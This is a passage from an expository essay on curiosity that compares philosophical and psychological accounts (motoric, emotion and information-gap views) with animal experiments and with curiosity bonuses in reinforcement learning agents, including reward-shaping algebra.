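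The mechanism seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, even when the model doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by a well-known computer scientist, the model named one he hadn't written. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it answered instead of declining because it recognised his name. This resembles the error in Nagel's envelope example, which is to confuse recognising a thing with knowing what one wants to know about it.

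These experiments are evidence that language models have an imperfect ignorance signal. They don't show that a model represents *itself* as ignorant, since the signal could lead it to write "I don't know" without such a representation. They also show no motive to find out. The model that declines to name Batkin's sport doesn't then look for it. In this it is like the reader who notices that she can't name the head of UEFA and turns the page. Ferrando and colleagues found that the patterns were already present before the model was trained as a chat assistant. That training seems to have connected them to refusals, but different training could have connected them to a search or a guess.

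## Curiosity as a basic drive to investigate

A young rat investigates a new maze eagerly, though it may have no question in mind and no concept of knowledge. It is almost the opposite of a language model that registers its ignorance and does nothing about it. The least demanding accounts of curiosity start from this urge to investigate and are meant to require neither a question nor a concept of knowledge.

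### A drive for information

Kidd and Hayden suggest treating curiosity, for now, as "a drive state for information". On this account, people and animals want information for several overlapping reasons, just as they want food and water. The drive can be internal or external, and conscious or unconscious.

Many psychologists define curiosity as an interest in information for its own sake. Kidd and Hayden find this definition appealing but hard to apply to animals and babies, who can't explain why they do things. A monkey may work for a chance to look at its surroundings because the view interests it, or because it expects to see something useful.

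Their definition can include very simple creatures. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, searches nearby for about 15 minutes on a new patch and then abruptly makes large movements in a new direction. This behaviour gives the worm both food and information about where food is. A network of three neurons could produce it.

If every bit of information counts, a visitor who pressed the coin machine's button all day would satisfy the drive as fully as anyone could. Kidd and Hayden think the purpose of curiosity is to motivate learning, which suggests that the lamp would satisfy it better, but they don't include that purpose in their short definition.

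### The motoric view in four steps

Carruthers thinks that Kidd and Hayden's drive may be an early version of his own motoric view, if it moves an animal to do things that tend to produce information without representing information as the goal. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* models curiosity on states such as fear and disgust, which begin with an appraisal of what something means for the creature and immediately prompt it to act. In the young rat, this would happen in four steps:

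1. The rat's brain registers that its surroundings are unfamiliar, through an ignorance signal like the one in the cat with the mechanical toy.
2. The signal activates investigative movements, such as approaching and sniffing. The rat doesn't decide to start them, and it will carry them out unless something holds them back.
3. The brain predicts what each movement will look and feel like, and evaluates the prediction. If the expected reward outweighs the effort, sniffing the next corner seems attractive. In other words, it has positive valence.
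4. The rat sniffs and learns something, which is rewarding. The reward strengthens the movements that led to it.

Carruthers cites an experiment in which people pressed keys to move a figure up or down a screen, depending on whether a word was a noun or an adjective. They were faster when this moved the figure towards a pleasant word or away from an unpleasant one, although the word's pleasantness was irrelevant to the task. So a positive appraisal seems to trigger an abstract impulse to get closer, whatever movement that requires. The experiment doesn't show that ignorance triggers the same impulse, which is the part of the theory specific to curiosity.

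Each step can be stronger or weaker. As the rat gets to know the maze, its ignorance signal weakens, and so do its impulse to explore and the attraction of exploring. Its curiosity therefore fades gradually, and the theory can explain this without attributing a complicated question to the rat.

Valence also makes curiosity comparable with other motives. Suppose that for one of the hungry rats that explored fresh bedding before eating, exploring is worth 5 at first and the food is worth 4. The rat explores first, but it learns less each minute, and it starts to eat when the value of exploring drops below 4. Even bumblebees seem to compare different goods and harms on a common scale, since they will put up with more heat for a stronger sugar solution.

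Carruthers explains how people become curious about subjects that seem far removed from sniffing, such as the origin of the universe. On his account, learning about a topic is rewarding, which makes investigating it further more attractive, so people's interests grow from accidents of experience. He says people look at a bad car accident even when they know it will upset them because resisting the urge to look is itself unpleasant and terrible events are likely to provide a lot of information.

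### What animals give up to be informed

In the best-known experiments, researchers offer an animal information that it can't use. In one described by Kidd and Hayden, monkeys chose between two gambles, each with an equal chance of a large or a small squirt of juice after 2.25 seconds. The only difference was that one gamble came with a cue that immediately showed which squirt was coming. The monkeys reliably chose the gamble with the cue. By varying the amount of juice, the experimenters found that the monkeys valued the information about 25% as much as the juice itself, and gave up more juice for it when the stakes were higher.

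People behave similarly. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, human participants chose the informative offer 69% of the time and would pay an average of one cent for it, or 17% of the expected reward. One monkey would give up 0.048 ml of juice, or 16% of the expected reward. Nagel reports that monkeys in another gambling experiment gave up the most juice when the odds were close to 50–50, where the outcome carries the most information.

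Birds will give up far more for advance information. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* describes the usual design. One option leads to food 20% of the time, and a signal shows at once whether food will come ten seconds later. The other leads to food 50% of the time, but its signals don't indicate whether food will come. Pigeons and starlings often prefer the informative option anyway. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* reports that they do so even when it provides 80% less food, while rats will give up at least 20%.

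It is less clear that the birds want to be informed. *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* reports that most accounts of these choices assume that the animal ignores the signal for "no food". A pigeon that did this would compare a signal that always means food with signals that mean food half the time, without accounting for how rarely the first signal appears. It would be attracted to the signal for food rather than to information. Hunger also affects what pigeons choose. In *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food*, pigeons preferred a shorter wait for food to earlier information when they were hungry, and had no preference once they had been eating freely.

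Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, found that starlings strongly preferred the less profitable option when a signal of the outcome came just after their choice, but not when it came just before the outcome. They suggest that early information is normally useful, because a predator that knows its prey will escape can abandon the chase. This would explain why a taste for early information evolved, and that taste could still be a form of curiosity.

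Monkeys also look for signals that give them no new information. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, they searched for a second cue about their juice reward even when the first had already shown what it would be. Their anticipatory licking depended on the first cue whether or not they found the second, so they hadn't mistaken the search for a condition of getting the reward. Part of a cue's appeal may therefore come from its past association with juice.

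Experiments without food rewards avoid some of these problems. Nagel describes rhesus monkeys that learned to undo six catches and levers in the right order, although they could see that the device contained nothing to eat. She also describes rats that, after going left in a forked maze, tended to go right the next time. This tendency largely disappeared when both branches led quickly to the same place, so the rats were seeking the less familiar place and not just a change of direction.

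But not every animal investigates everything. In *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations*, capuchins placed objects on a machine to activate it when this could earn them food. They stopped when there was no immediate food, even though testing an object would have helped them on the next trial. The motoric view is compatible with this result because it predicts that each species has its own investigative movements, and testing objects on a machine may not be one of the capuchin's.

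Bees are the hardest case. Before they begin to forage, they make exploratory flights around the hive and build a crude map of the landscape, which they use later. Carruthers's theory allows such animals to be curious because none of the steps it describes requires concepts. But he says he knows of no evidence that the mechanisms behind this behaviour in insects resemble those in mammals.

### Curiosity or reflex?

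Ivan Pavlov noticed that dogs turn towards anything new. He called this the "what-is-it?" reflex and considered it a form of curiosity. Kidd and Hayden mention a broad definition on which any mechanism that guides an organism towards new information counts as curiosity. Both Pavlov's reflex and a newborn's tendency to look at areas of high contrast would then qualify.

The last two steps of the motoric view let it distinguish curiosity from a mere impulse to approach new things. For example, two animals in the room with the lamp might both have an impulse to approach anything new. The first always approaches in the same way. The second stays only while it is learning, and it stays away if the floor gives it a shock that outweighs its interest. If it once discovered something by pulling a cord, it pulls cords more often. Only the second animal evaluates its investigations and finds learning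 rewarding.

Monkeys that give up rewards for information are like the second animal, if information is really what they are after. The bees' flights alone don't show which kind of animal a bee is. It would help to know whether bees explore a confusing landscape for longer than a simple one, and whether they will give up sugar to do so.

### Chip, who never has to look

If curiosity is an urge to investigate, someone who never investigates seems unlikely to have it. Friedman (2026), in *The Examined Life*, imagines a man called Chip with a device in his brain that detects when he becomes curious about a question and, a moment later, gives him knowledge of the answer. Chip therefore never acts on his curiosity. When he wakes up in a hotel and wonders where he is, he doesn't look around or search his memory, because he already knows.

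Friedman compares Chip with X, a man who has taken a drug that removes all interest in learning anything. X wouldn't survive long, since he wouldn't check, for example, whether the ice on a lake was solid. But on an ordinary walk the two men would behave much alike, because neither would look around to find anything out, so if Chip is curious and X is not, their behaviour on the walk doesn't show the difference.

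She uses "curiosity" broadly, for any state in which a question arises for someone, and her main aim is to show that inquiry is valuable in itself. The example is still a useful test of the motoric view, which can partly accommodate it. The view requires an impulse to investigate, but the impulse need not lead to action. Chip could feel an urge to lift the lid when he sees the sealed box, and the urge could disappear as soon as he knows the colour. The owner of the envelope on the hall table has a similar urge, but hers lasts and she has to suppress it.

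After a few years, however, Chip has no reason to expect that lifting a lid will teach him anything, so doing so should stop seeming attractive. At most, he would keep whatever attraction to investigating is innate. On the motoric view, Chip's curiosity should therefore weaken with time, but Friedman's description allows him to remain as curious as ever. The question view avoids this problem because a question can arise for Chip whether or not any action appeals to him.

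A defender of the motoric view could accept this result as a prediction about people who always received answers at once. But if Chip still wonders about the ball and is still pleased to learn its colour, it seems odd to deny that he is curious just because lifting the lid no longer appeals to him.

### How much of this a bonus-driven agent has

The ordinary prediction-error agent does not appraise its ignorance before it acts, since its error exists only after the outcome. It is attracted to the lamp because pressing the button has earned it a bonus before. Suppose the agent considers only immediate reward and values a press at 0.5 when its world model masters the lamp's rule. Each later press earns nothing and lowers that value by 10%. If the best alternative is worth 0.2, the agent will press nine more times before it leaves, although it already predicts the lamp perfectly. A planner that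 compares actions by how much it expects its world models to disagree about the outcome would leave much sooner, because its choice depends on what it currently doesn't know.

The standard agent also does not start with special movements for investigating. It acts more or less at random until rewards shape its behaviour. This does not necessarily disqualify it, because the motoric view allows investigative behaviour to be learned. A bigger difference is that an animal has an impulse to investigate before it makes any decision, and it can suppress that impulse. In a standard agent, the policy selects an action, so there is no separate impulse to suppress.

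Learned action values come closer to what Carruthers describes. They make some actions more likely than others and put the bonus on the same scale as the task reward. If the bonus has a weight of 0.5, an expected bonus of 1 for opening the box counts the same as a task reward of 0.5. The agent will open the box if the alternative is a task reward of 0.4, but not if it is 0.6.

In the motoric view, however, a *prediction* of the action and its results seems attractive. Nagel explains that *model-free* agents store the value of an action from past experience, while *model-based* agents can simulate actions they have never tried. Plan2Explore, which learns from imagined sequences of actions, is therefore more like Carruthers's animal than the Mario agent is.

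Some bonuses come closer than others to rewarding learning. Carruthers says that the reward comes from a *reduction* in the ignorance signal. A bonus for information gain fits this well, but a prediction-error bonus rewards the agent for being wrong, and a disagreement bonus rewards it for being where its ignorance is high.

Nagel views prediction error more favorably. She compares surprise to the signals behind thirst. Certain neurons in the forebrain respond to the concentration of ions, but the function of thirst is to keep the whole body's fluids in balance. Similarly, the brain detects surprise, which usually means that the animal is gaining knowledge. Such a signal can sometimes mislead without losing its function. She suggests that animals may avoid getting stuck at coin machines partly because they rarely come across one.

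It is also disputed whether a single number, such as a reward, can have valence. Carruthers thinks valence represents how valuable something is at the moment, and an agent's learned values seem to represent something like that. They guide its choices, and experience corrects them. But things seem good or bad to an animal, whereas the sign of a reward can be arbitrary. If an agent runs forever with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, subtracting 5 from every reward lowers every value by 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. All the values may then be negative, but the agent's best choices stay the same.

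One answer is that valence is relative, so an action seems attractive if it is better than the alternatives. This can explain trade-offs, but it makes "seems attractive" mean little more than "ranks higher". If valence must also involve feeling, as some accounts of emotion hold, a ranking isn't enough for valence.

The Mario agent is curious under Kidd and Hayden's broad definition, because its bonus guides it towards new information. It has some of what the motoric view requires, namely learned attractions and an imperfect version of rewarding learning, but it does not appraise its ignorance. A planner that used disagreement to choose its actions, and was rewarded when that disagreement fell, would have nearly everything the view requires, but it would lack impulses it could suppress. If valence is only a matter of how values guide choice, this planner would be very close to being curious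 in the motoric sense.

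## Curiosity as an epistemic emotion

A planner may feel nothing when it ranks opening the box above its other options, but curious people usually feel something. They may also lean in, stare and find it hard to think about anything else. Many psychologists understand an *emotion* as a bundle of such changes, set off by how someone evaluates her situation. For example, when a hiker registers that a bear is dangerous, she feels afraid, her heart races and she gets ready to run. On the emotion account, curiosity is a similar bundle. It belongs with surprise and confusion among the *epistemic emotions*, which have to do with knowledge.

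### What makes an emotion epistemic

In *Epistemic emotions*, the philosopher Adam Morton discusses emotions that are "specifically directed at epistemic ends", such as finding out the truth. Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock argue in *A Fitting Definition of Epistemic Emotions* that this is too broad as a definition. A researcher who fears that colleagues will expose him as a fraud may work hard to find things out, and someone may feel guilty about not knowing a country's history, but these are ordinary fear and guilt that happen to be about knowledge.

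Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock look instead at when an emotion is *fitting*, meaning that the situation merits it. If a demon threatened to kill you unless you feared a potato, your fear would be useful but not fitting, because potatoes aren't dangerous. Surprise is fitting when a fact conflicts with your expectations, which implies that they were in some way wrong. That is an epistemic evaluation, an assessment of how well a mind matches the world. On their definition, an emotion is epistemic if such an evaluation is what makes it fitting, whatever the emotion is about. Guilt about ignorance doesn't qualify, because guilt is fitting when someone has done wrong.

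Curiosity seems to qualify as an epistemic emotion because it is plausibly fitting only when a person still has something to find out or work out, which is an assessment of where she stands on a question. This condition has to be broad enough to include Emma, who knows where her keys are but can't recall it.

### Surprise, confusion, interest and wonder

Curiosity differs from surprise in that it concerns something still unknown rather than an expectation that has already failed. A visitor who opens a box expecting to find something inside is surprised when it is empty. The owner of a sealed envelope is curious about what it contains, though nothing about it has surprised her.

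The emotion of surprise also differs from the quantity that programmers call surprise. If a fair coin lands HHTHTTTH, the sequence had a probability of 1/256 and so carries 8 bits of surprise, the same as eight heads in a row. But Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock point out that only the run of heads should surprise someone who thinks the coin is fair. One likely reason is that it casts doubt on that belief.

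Confusion is closer to curiosity. The psychologist Paul Silvia found that people were interested in things they judged to be new and complex but thought they could understand. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (Erdemli, Audrin and Sander, 2025) builds on his work. A person who can't make sense of something new and complex is more likely to be confused, and her confusion may turn into frustration or boredom.

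Silvia wrote about interest, and researchers disagree about whether interest and curiosity are the same. Erdemli and colleagues use "interest" to mean the enjoyment of knowledge a person already has. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* suggests that people are interested when they need only keep paying attention, and curious when finding out requires them to do something. On this view, a visitor who presses the lamp's button to discover its rule would be curious, while one who just watches her would be interested.

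Morton describes a scientist who glimpses connections between facts in her data and feels wonder at them. This emotion responds to something she already partly sees, so it differs from the activity of wondering about a question.

### The scientist who isn't curious

Morton distinguishes three meanings of words like "curiosity". As a character trait, it is a tendency to look into things. As a virtue, it is a disposition to do so at the right times and to the right degree. As an emotion, it is a temporary state that influences what a person thinks and does. A sceptic could say that good inquiry requires only the virtue, and that any emotion is a side effect.

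Morton imagines a superbly trained scientist who wants a successful career but has no curiosity about her subject. She may make important discoveries, but she is unlikely to lead the subject in a radically new direction or to risk a lifetime of obscurity on work that seems important to her.

In another of his examples, a chemist is testing whether the plastic in babies' bottles could cause cancer. She has ruled out the obvious ways a known carcinogen might form, but a less obvious process could still produce it. She can't just set aside an afternoon to check for that, so the possibility has to nag at her to keep her alert to it while she does other things. If she also notices that an enzyme isn't breaking down a protein as it should, curiosity about why can keep her watching for clues in the same way.

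Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock doubt that inquiry requires any particular emotion. They say a scholar could do excellent research for money and fame. They also cite Frank Borman, who commanded the first mission to fly around the moon. He said that exploring space didn't interest him and that he went to help the United States win the Space Race. Morton can accept such cases because he claims only that creatures like us would find complicated inquiries very hard to sustain without epistemic emotions. Curiosity may still be an emotion even if people can inquire without it.

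Morton calls curiosity an emotion because it occurs at particular times, sets off deep instinctive routines, motivates action and can be felt. Erdemli and colleagues add evidence from psychological studies, which have linked curiosity to dilated pupils, a characteristic bodily expression, a distinct feeling and a tendency to explore.

But hunger also comes and goes, changes the body, feels a certain way and moves people to act, and few would call it an emotion. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* treats curiosity as an *affective state*, a broad class that includes moods, desires and pains as well as emotions, and leaves open whether it is an emotion. Erdemli and colleagues consider curiosity both an emotion and the anticipation of a reward, and suspect that the choice between these descriptions mostly reflects different research traditions.

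An empty stomach can make someone hungry no matter how she evaluates her situation. If curiosity depends on how she evaluates what she doesn't know, it is more like fear than hunger in this respect, and that difference seems important.

### Which gaps make people curious

People ignore most of what they don't know. If noticing a gap in one's knowledge were enough to produce a desire to fill it, Erdemli and colleagues remark, encyclopedias would be addictive. In their model, automatic evaluations called *appraisals* determine which gaps make a person curious. They adapt a theory by the psychologist Klaus Scherer, which sorts appraisals into four groups:

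- *Relevance* covers how new and how pleasant something is, and whether it matters to the person's needs or goals.
- *Implications* include how certain and how unexpected the consequences are.
- *Coping potential* is the person's ability to control what happens or adjust to it.
- *Norms* are her own values and those of her society.

When a gap in someone's knowledge seems relevant, she becomes curious if she thinks she can cope with the answer. If she thinks she can't, she becomes anxious and avoids finding out. Someone who suspects an affair may want to know the truth if she could then repair the marriage or leave it, but she may prefer not to know if she can't afford a divorce. People can also be curious about gossip and gruesome crimes, as long as they feel able to handle what they learn.

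The model can explain why people become more curious about an answer after they try to guess it. Guessing gives them a stake in the answer, because they will now learn whether they were right, even though it gives them no new information about the answer itself.

However, coping potential covers two different abilities. In Silvia's research it is the ability to understand something, while in the example of the affair it is the ability to live with the answer. A spouse would easily understand the news but might not be able to live with it, whereas most people could live with any answer to a technical physics question they don't understand.

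Friedman's deadly box is another difficulty for the model. Its contents matter a great deal to anyone standing in front of it, and nobody could cope with learning them, so the model predicts anxiety instead of curiosity. But it seems possible to be curious and terrified at once. Erdemli and colleagues say a different case would refute their model, that of someone curious about something that seems neither relevant nor manageable. To test this, researchers need a measure of relevance that doesn't depend on curiosity. Otherwise they could always conclude that a question must have mattered to anyone who was curious about it.

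### A feeling of needing information

Goupil and Proust (2023), in *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling*, give feeling the central role. They argue that curiosity arises when a creature evaluates its own need for information and predicts how likely it is to gain significant information by exploring its surroundings. The sealed box meets both conditions for a visitor who wants to know the colour, but the coin machine fails the second once she knows the coin is fair.

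A *metacognitive feeling* is a feeling about how one's own thinking is going, such as the sense that a forgotten name is on the tip of one's tongue. Psyche's *How ‘feelings about thinking’ help us navigate our world* describes these feelings as mostly mild, so people may have to reflect to notice them fully. Goupil and Proust think young children and animals can feel curiosity, because a creature can monitor its need for information without having a concept of knowledge.

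Some evidence links curiosity to feelings of this kind. In the *Piquing Curiosity* experiments, people saw new scenes or heard new songs, some of which shared features with things they had encountered earlier. The shared features made them more curious. They were most curious when they experienced déjà vu, and were then also more inclined to spend limited resources on finding out more. People don't seem to expect such differences. In a survey reported in *The tip-of-the-tongue state and curiosity* (Metcalfe, Schwartz and Bloom, 2017), people expected to feel an equally strong urge to google an answer whether they were sure they didn't know it or had it on the tip of their tongue.

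*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* accepts Goupil and Proust's claim that nonconceptual signals start curiosity off, but argues that the feeling need not have a basic role in explaining behaviour. The feeling may help explain why people report being curious, but the signal and the impulses it triggers can already explain why they investigate. The paper also suggests that metacognitive feelings are probably less widespread among animals than curiosity is.

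The experiments on déjà vu don't settle whether the feeling causes the willingness to search, because a partial match with memory could cause both. To find out, researchers would have to change the feeling without changing the signal, and it is hard to see how they could do that in a rat. Goupil and Proust could reply that the feeling is the signal, in the form that motivates the animal. But if that is all a feeling is, a fairly simple program could have one.

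### Appraisals in a bonus-driven agent

Novelty is the easiest appraisal to find in a machine. Visit counts and random network distillation both measure it, and visit counts can do so before the agent acts.

The ability to understand also has a counterpart in a planner that expects 1 bit from the box and 0 from a fair coin, since the planner has in effect estimated where it can learn something. Fernandez Velasco and Loev (2024) propose in *Metacognitive feelings* that a metacognitive feeling ranges from unpleasant to pleasant according to how fast the creature expects its prediction errors to fall. A program could also estimate this rate, which would be high for the first few presses of the lamp's button and zero for a well-tested coin.

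It is harder to find a counterpart in artificial agents to the ability to live with an answer. An agent can learn that opening a certain box reduces its task reward, and it will then leave the box shut. But in the standard setup, the loss comes from what happens after the box is opened. Bad news can't hurt such an agent the way learning of an affair hurts a person, unless its designers make its reward depend on what it believes.

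Bonuses for information gain mostly leave out personal relevance. Suppose a room has two sealed boxes, each with a coloured ball inside, and the colour of one ball indicates which door leads to a task reward. Opening either box gives the agent the same 1-bit bonus. The agent may learn to open the useful box first, but only because of the task reward. In Erdemli and colleagues' model, by contrast, personal relevance makes a person more curious.

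A designer could imitate this by multiplying each bonus by a relevance score, such as 0.9 for the useful box and 0.1 for the other. But if the score measures how much the answer would help the agent earn task reward, the agent is seeking the answer as a means to that reward. Erdemli and colleagues define curiosity as wanting knowledge that is not a means to a goal, and they admit that goal-relevance fits this definition awkwardly. A person can also care about a topic because she has enjoyed learning about it for years. An agent that has earned many bonuses from lamps comes to value lamps in a somewhat similar way, though an agent trained only on the bonus has no other concerns that lamps could be relevant to.

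The agent's policy gives it something like an action tendency, but an agent that exists only in a video game undergoes no bodily change. Curiosity also improves people's memory for the answers they were waiting for, and sometimes for unrelated things they saw while waiting. A standard reward bonus changes where the agent goes, and therefore what it sees, but it doesn't make the agent's world model learn better from a given observation.

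### Felt and unfelt curiosity

The formulas for a bonus do not determine whether the agent feels anything. If an emotion has to be felt, two people could agree about every line of an agent's program and still disagree about whether it is curious. To resolve the disagreement, they would need a theory of which physical systems have experiences. Erdemli and colleagues include a conscious feeling among the effects of the appraisals, along with arousal and a tendency to approach. Someone who considers the feeling essential has to suspend judgment about the planner, however good its appraisals are.

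Morton thinks it is too simple to identify an emotion with a feeling, and he says that emotions often involve no conscious feeling. A woman may have come to dislike her husband without knowing it, even though she reads every story about divorce she comes across. Her dislike is real because it affects what she notices and does. On a *functional* theory like this, which defines an emotion by what it does, an agent without experiences could still be curious.

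Existing designs don't meet even that standard, though they come closer. The planner stays interested in the box until the box is opened, but this interest doesn't affect what the planner notices while it is doing something else. The chemist's curiosity about the enzyme, by contrast, makes her notice clues in experiments she is running for other reasons. Engineers could build a planner whose unanswered questions directed its attention and memory in this way, and on a functional theory there would be good reason to say it had the emotion. Someone who thinks curiosity must be felt would still want to know whether the planner felt anything.

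## Curiosity as an unpleasant gap and as a pleasure of learning

If curiosity is a feeling, it can be pleasant or unpleasant. A visitor who has to wait before opening the sealed box may look forward to seeing the ball, or she may be annoyed that she can't see it yet. Some psychologists treat the annoyance as basic and describe curiosity as a gap in their knowledge that people want to close. Others start from the pleasure of finding out. Similarly, designers of bonus-driven agents can reward an agent for reducing its uncertainty or penalise it for the uncertainty that remains.

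### The information gap

In *The psychology of curiosity*, the economist George Loewenstein (1994) describes curiosity as a "cognitively induced deprivation" that arises when someone perceives a gap in her knowledge. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) summarise this as a gap between what she knows and what she wants to know. What she wants to know serves as a *reference point*, a level against which people judge what they have. For example, a worker who expected a rise of £3,000 may be disappointed with £1,000, although she is better off than before.

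Golman and Loewenstein, in *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom*, compare questions to reference points. On this theory, ignorance is unpleasant only for someone who has the question in mind. A puzzle that someone can't solve may torment her and keep her working on it. Before she heard of the puzzle, she knew no more about the answer, but this didn't bother her because she had no question to measure her knowledge against.

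Loewenstein also wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, and why satisfying it is often disappointing. The disappointment makes sense if people are reacting to the gap, since a gap can bother them even when the answer is worth little.

Loewenstein's theory predicts that curiosity grows as the gap narrows. *Deprivation and discovery motives determine how it feels to be curious* (Noordewier and van Dijk, 2020) compares this to a nearly finished jigsaw puzzle, whose missing pieces attract more attention. A bonus for information gain, by contrast, is smaller when less remains to be learned. If a question has eight equally likely answers, learning the right one yields 3 bits, but if clues have already narrowed the answers to two, it yields only 1 bit.

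### Confidence and trivia questions

In 2009 Min Jeong Kang and colleagues tested people's curiosity with trivia questions. *The role of prior knowledge and curiosity in learning* (Wade and Kidd, 2019) reports that curiosity followed an inverted U, peaking when people had intermediate confidence in their guesses.

Information gain can produce the same inverted U if the question is whether the guess is right. Someone who gives her guess a probability of 0.5 has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is right, while someone who gives it 0.1 or 0.9 has about 0.47 bits. The inverted U therefore doesn't show that people find the gap unpleasant.

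Wade and Kidd gave 87 people a hundred trivia questions, such as which president the blueberry jelly bean was made for. They guessed each answer, then rated how close they thought they were to the correct one and how curious they were. Three assistants separately judged how close the guesses were. When people had guessed wrongly and knew it, their curiosity rose slightly with how close they thought they were (correlation 0.23), but hardly at all with how close they actually were (0.09).

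This fits the idea that the *perceived* gap matters, but the effect is small, since a correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in curiosity. The correlation may also reflect people's interests. Someone who likes reading about presidents is probably both more curious about them and more confident of being close.

Across all the questions, people were more curious when they thought their guess was right. This is hard to reconcile with the falling side of the inverted U, although a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a hunch from near certainty. Wade and Kidd suggest that people want to confirm their guesses as well as learn the answers.

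### Interest, deprivation and waiting

The psychologist Jordan Litman distinguishes two kinds of curiosity. *Interest* is the anticipation of the pleasure of learning something, and *deprivation* is an unsatisfied need to know. Questionnaires show a similar difference between people. In studies that Noordewier and van Dijk review, people who scored high on "deprivation sensitivity" also tended to be anxious and to want definite answers, while people who scored high on "joyous exploration" were more open to new things.

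The same person's curiosity can also feel better or worse depending on the situation. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo describes an experiment by Noordewier and van Dijk in WAMC's *Is Curiosity A Positive Or Negative Feeling?* They told participants that they would later watch a video containing "something with different shades of brown". Half expected to wait one minute and half expected to wait thirty, doing other tasks in the meantime. Both groups were equally curious, but those with the longer wait felt worse. In two of the three studies everyone expected the whole session to last equally long, so the prospect of extra work doesn't explain the difference. (The video showed Siberian grizzly bears.)

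If equally curious people can differ in how bad they feel, the strength of curiosity is not simply the strength of an unpleasant feeling. Noordewier and van Dijk propose that a long wait draws attention to what is missing, while a short one draws attention to the discovery ahead. They also expect curiosity to feel worse when the gap in knowledge is small and specific, but the evidence for this is weaker. One study linked having an answer on the tip of one's tongue to feelings of deprivation, and another linked it to positive feelings.

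Some people even prolong their curiosity. In a study of a lucky draw, participants enjoyed themselves more when they knew they had won a prize but not which one, especially if they could imagine attractive possibilities. Golman and Loewenstein mention readers who avoid spoilers because they want to discover a book's ending after getting all the clues. If curiosity were only an unpleasant lack, it would be hard to explain why anyone would choose to prolong it.

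### The pens

Nagel's example of the trick pens comes from one of four experiments by Hsee and Ruan in *The Pandora Effect*. In the first, 54 students waited in a room with pens that were supposedly left over from another study. According to Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*, half of them knew which pens would give a shock, while the rest knew only that some would. The students who didn't know which pens would shock them clicked more pens and got more shocks.

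Boredom would explain why students in both groups clicked pens, but not why one group clicked more. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* raises the possibility that the students wanted to try one pen of each kind, which takes more clicks when the pens look the same.

A second experiment, with the coloured stickers, controlled for this by giving each participant safe, shocking and uncertain pens. Anyone who only wanted to try a safe pen and a shocking pen could have clicked one of each and ignored the uncertain ones, but participants still clicked the uncertain ones most.

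Hsee and Ruan found the same effect with unpleasant sounds and pictures of insects. In the sound experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Aren't You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?*, 53 students faced 48 buttons labelled "nails", "water" or "?". The "nails" buttons played the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard.

Hsee and Ruan conclude that people have an inherent desire to resolve uncertainty, even when they expect the result to be unpleasant. People could want relief from not knowing or the pleasure of finding out, and we can't tell which from the number of clicks. Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* adds that people who acted to resolve the uncertainty felt worse overall. But they also received more of the unpleasant stimuli, so we can't tell from their mood either.

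People can still avoid information when they expect bad news. *The demand for and avoidance of information* reports experiments in which people sought information more when the question seemed important, when it had come up recently, and when they expected to like the answer.

### Two rewards with the same best behaviour

The two descriptions of curiosity correspond to two ways of rewarding an agent. Let H₀ be the agent's uncertainty at the start, and H₁, H₂ and so on its uncertainty after each step. At step *t*, counting from 0, the agent could receive either of these:

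- gain bonus = Hₜ − Hₜ₊₁
- penalty = −Hₜ₊₁

The gain bonus is positive when uncertainty falls and negative when it rises. The penalty reduces the agent's reward at every step for whatever uncertainty remains, so it resembles a deprivation that lasts until the agent finds the answer.

With a discount factor γ below 1, the total gain bonus is

(H₀ − H₁) + γ(H₁ − H₂) + γ²(H₂ − H₃) + …

H₁ appears twice, as −H₁ and as +γH₁, which together make −(1 − γ)H₁. The two terms with H₂ make −γ(1 − γ)H₂, and the pattern continues. The total is therefore

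H₀ − (1 − γ)(H₁ + γH₂ + γ²H₃ + …) = H₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Hₜ₊₁

The sum on the right is the discounted total of the penalty with its sign reversed. The agent can't change H₀ if the set of hypotheses is fixed, and 1 − γ is a positive constant, so the behaviour that earns the largest gain bonus also incurs the smallest penalty.

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proved the same result for bodily needs. They define an animal's *drive* as the distance between its internal state and an ideal one, such as the right body temperature, and its reward as the reduction in that distance. An animal that maximises discounted reward then also minimises its discounted deprivation. They leave the reward of novelty to future work, but the algebra is the same whether the quantity being reduced is hunger or uncertainty.

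In the room, the visitor's uncertainty about the ball is 1 bit until she opens the box and 0 afterwards. With γ = 0.9, an agent in her position would receive these totals:

| Reward | Opens the box at once | Opens it three steps later | Advantage of opening at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain bonus | 1 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.271 |
| Penalty | 0 | −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71 | 2.71 |
| Penalty multiplied by 1 − γ | 0 | −0.271 | 0.271 |

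The unscaled penalty punishes delay ten times as heavily, but this can change the best behaviour only if the agent has other rewards, such as a task reward. If γ is exactly 1, the total gain bonus depends only on the agent's uncertainty at the start and at the end, so only the penalty gives the agent a reason to hurry.

Neither reward would lead the agent to put off opening the box in order to enjoy the suspense. The participants in the lucky draw and the readers who avoid spoilers must want something that both formulas leave out.

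### Where the preference for knowing comes from

The equivalence is closely related to *potential-based reward shaping*, a method that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. A designer gives each situation a number, its *potential*, that says how promising it is. The agent then receives an extra reward at each step:

shaping reward = γ × new potential − old potential

Ng and colleagues proved that a reward of this form never changes which behaviour is best, whatever potentials the designer chooses. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) extended the result to potentials that depend on what an agent has learned so far, showing that rewards based on them never change which learning method is best.

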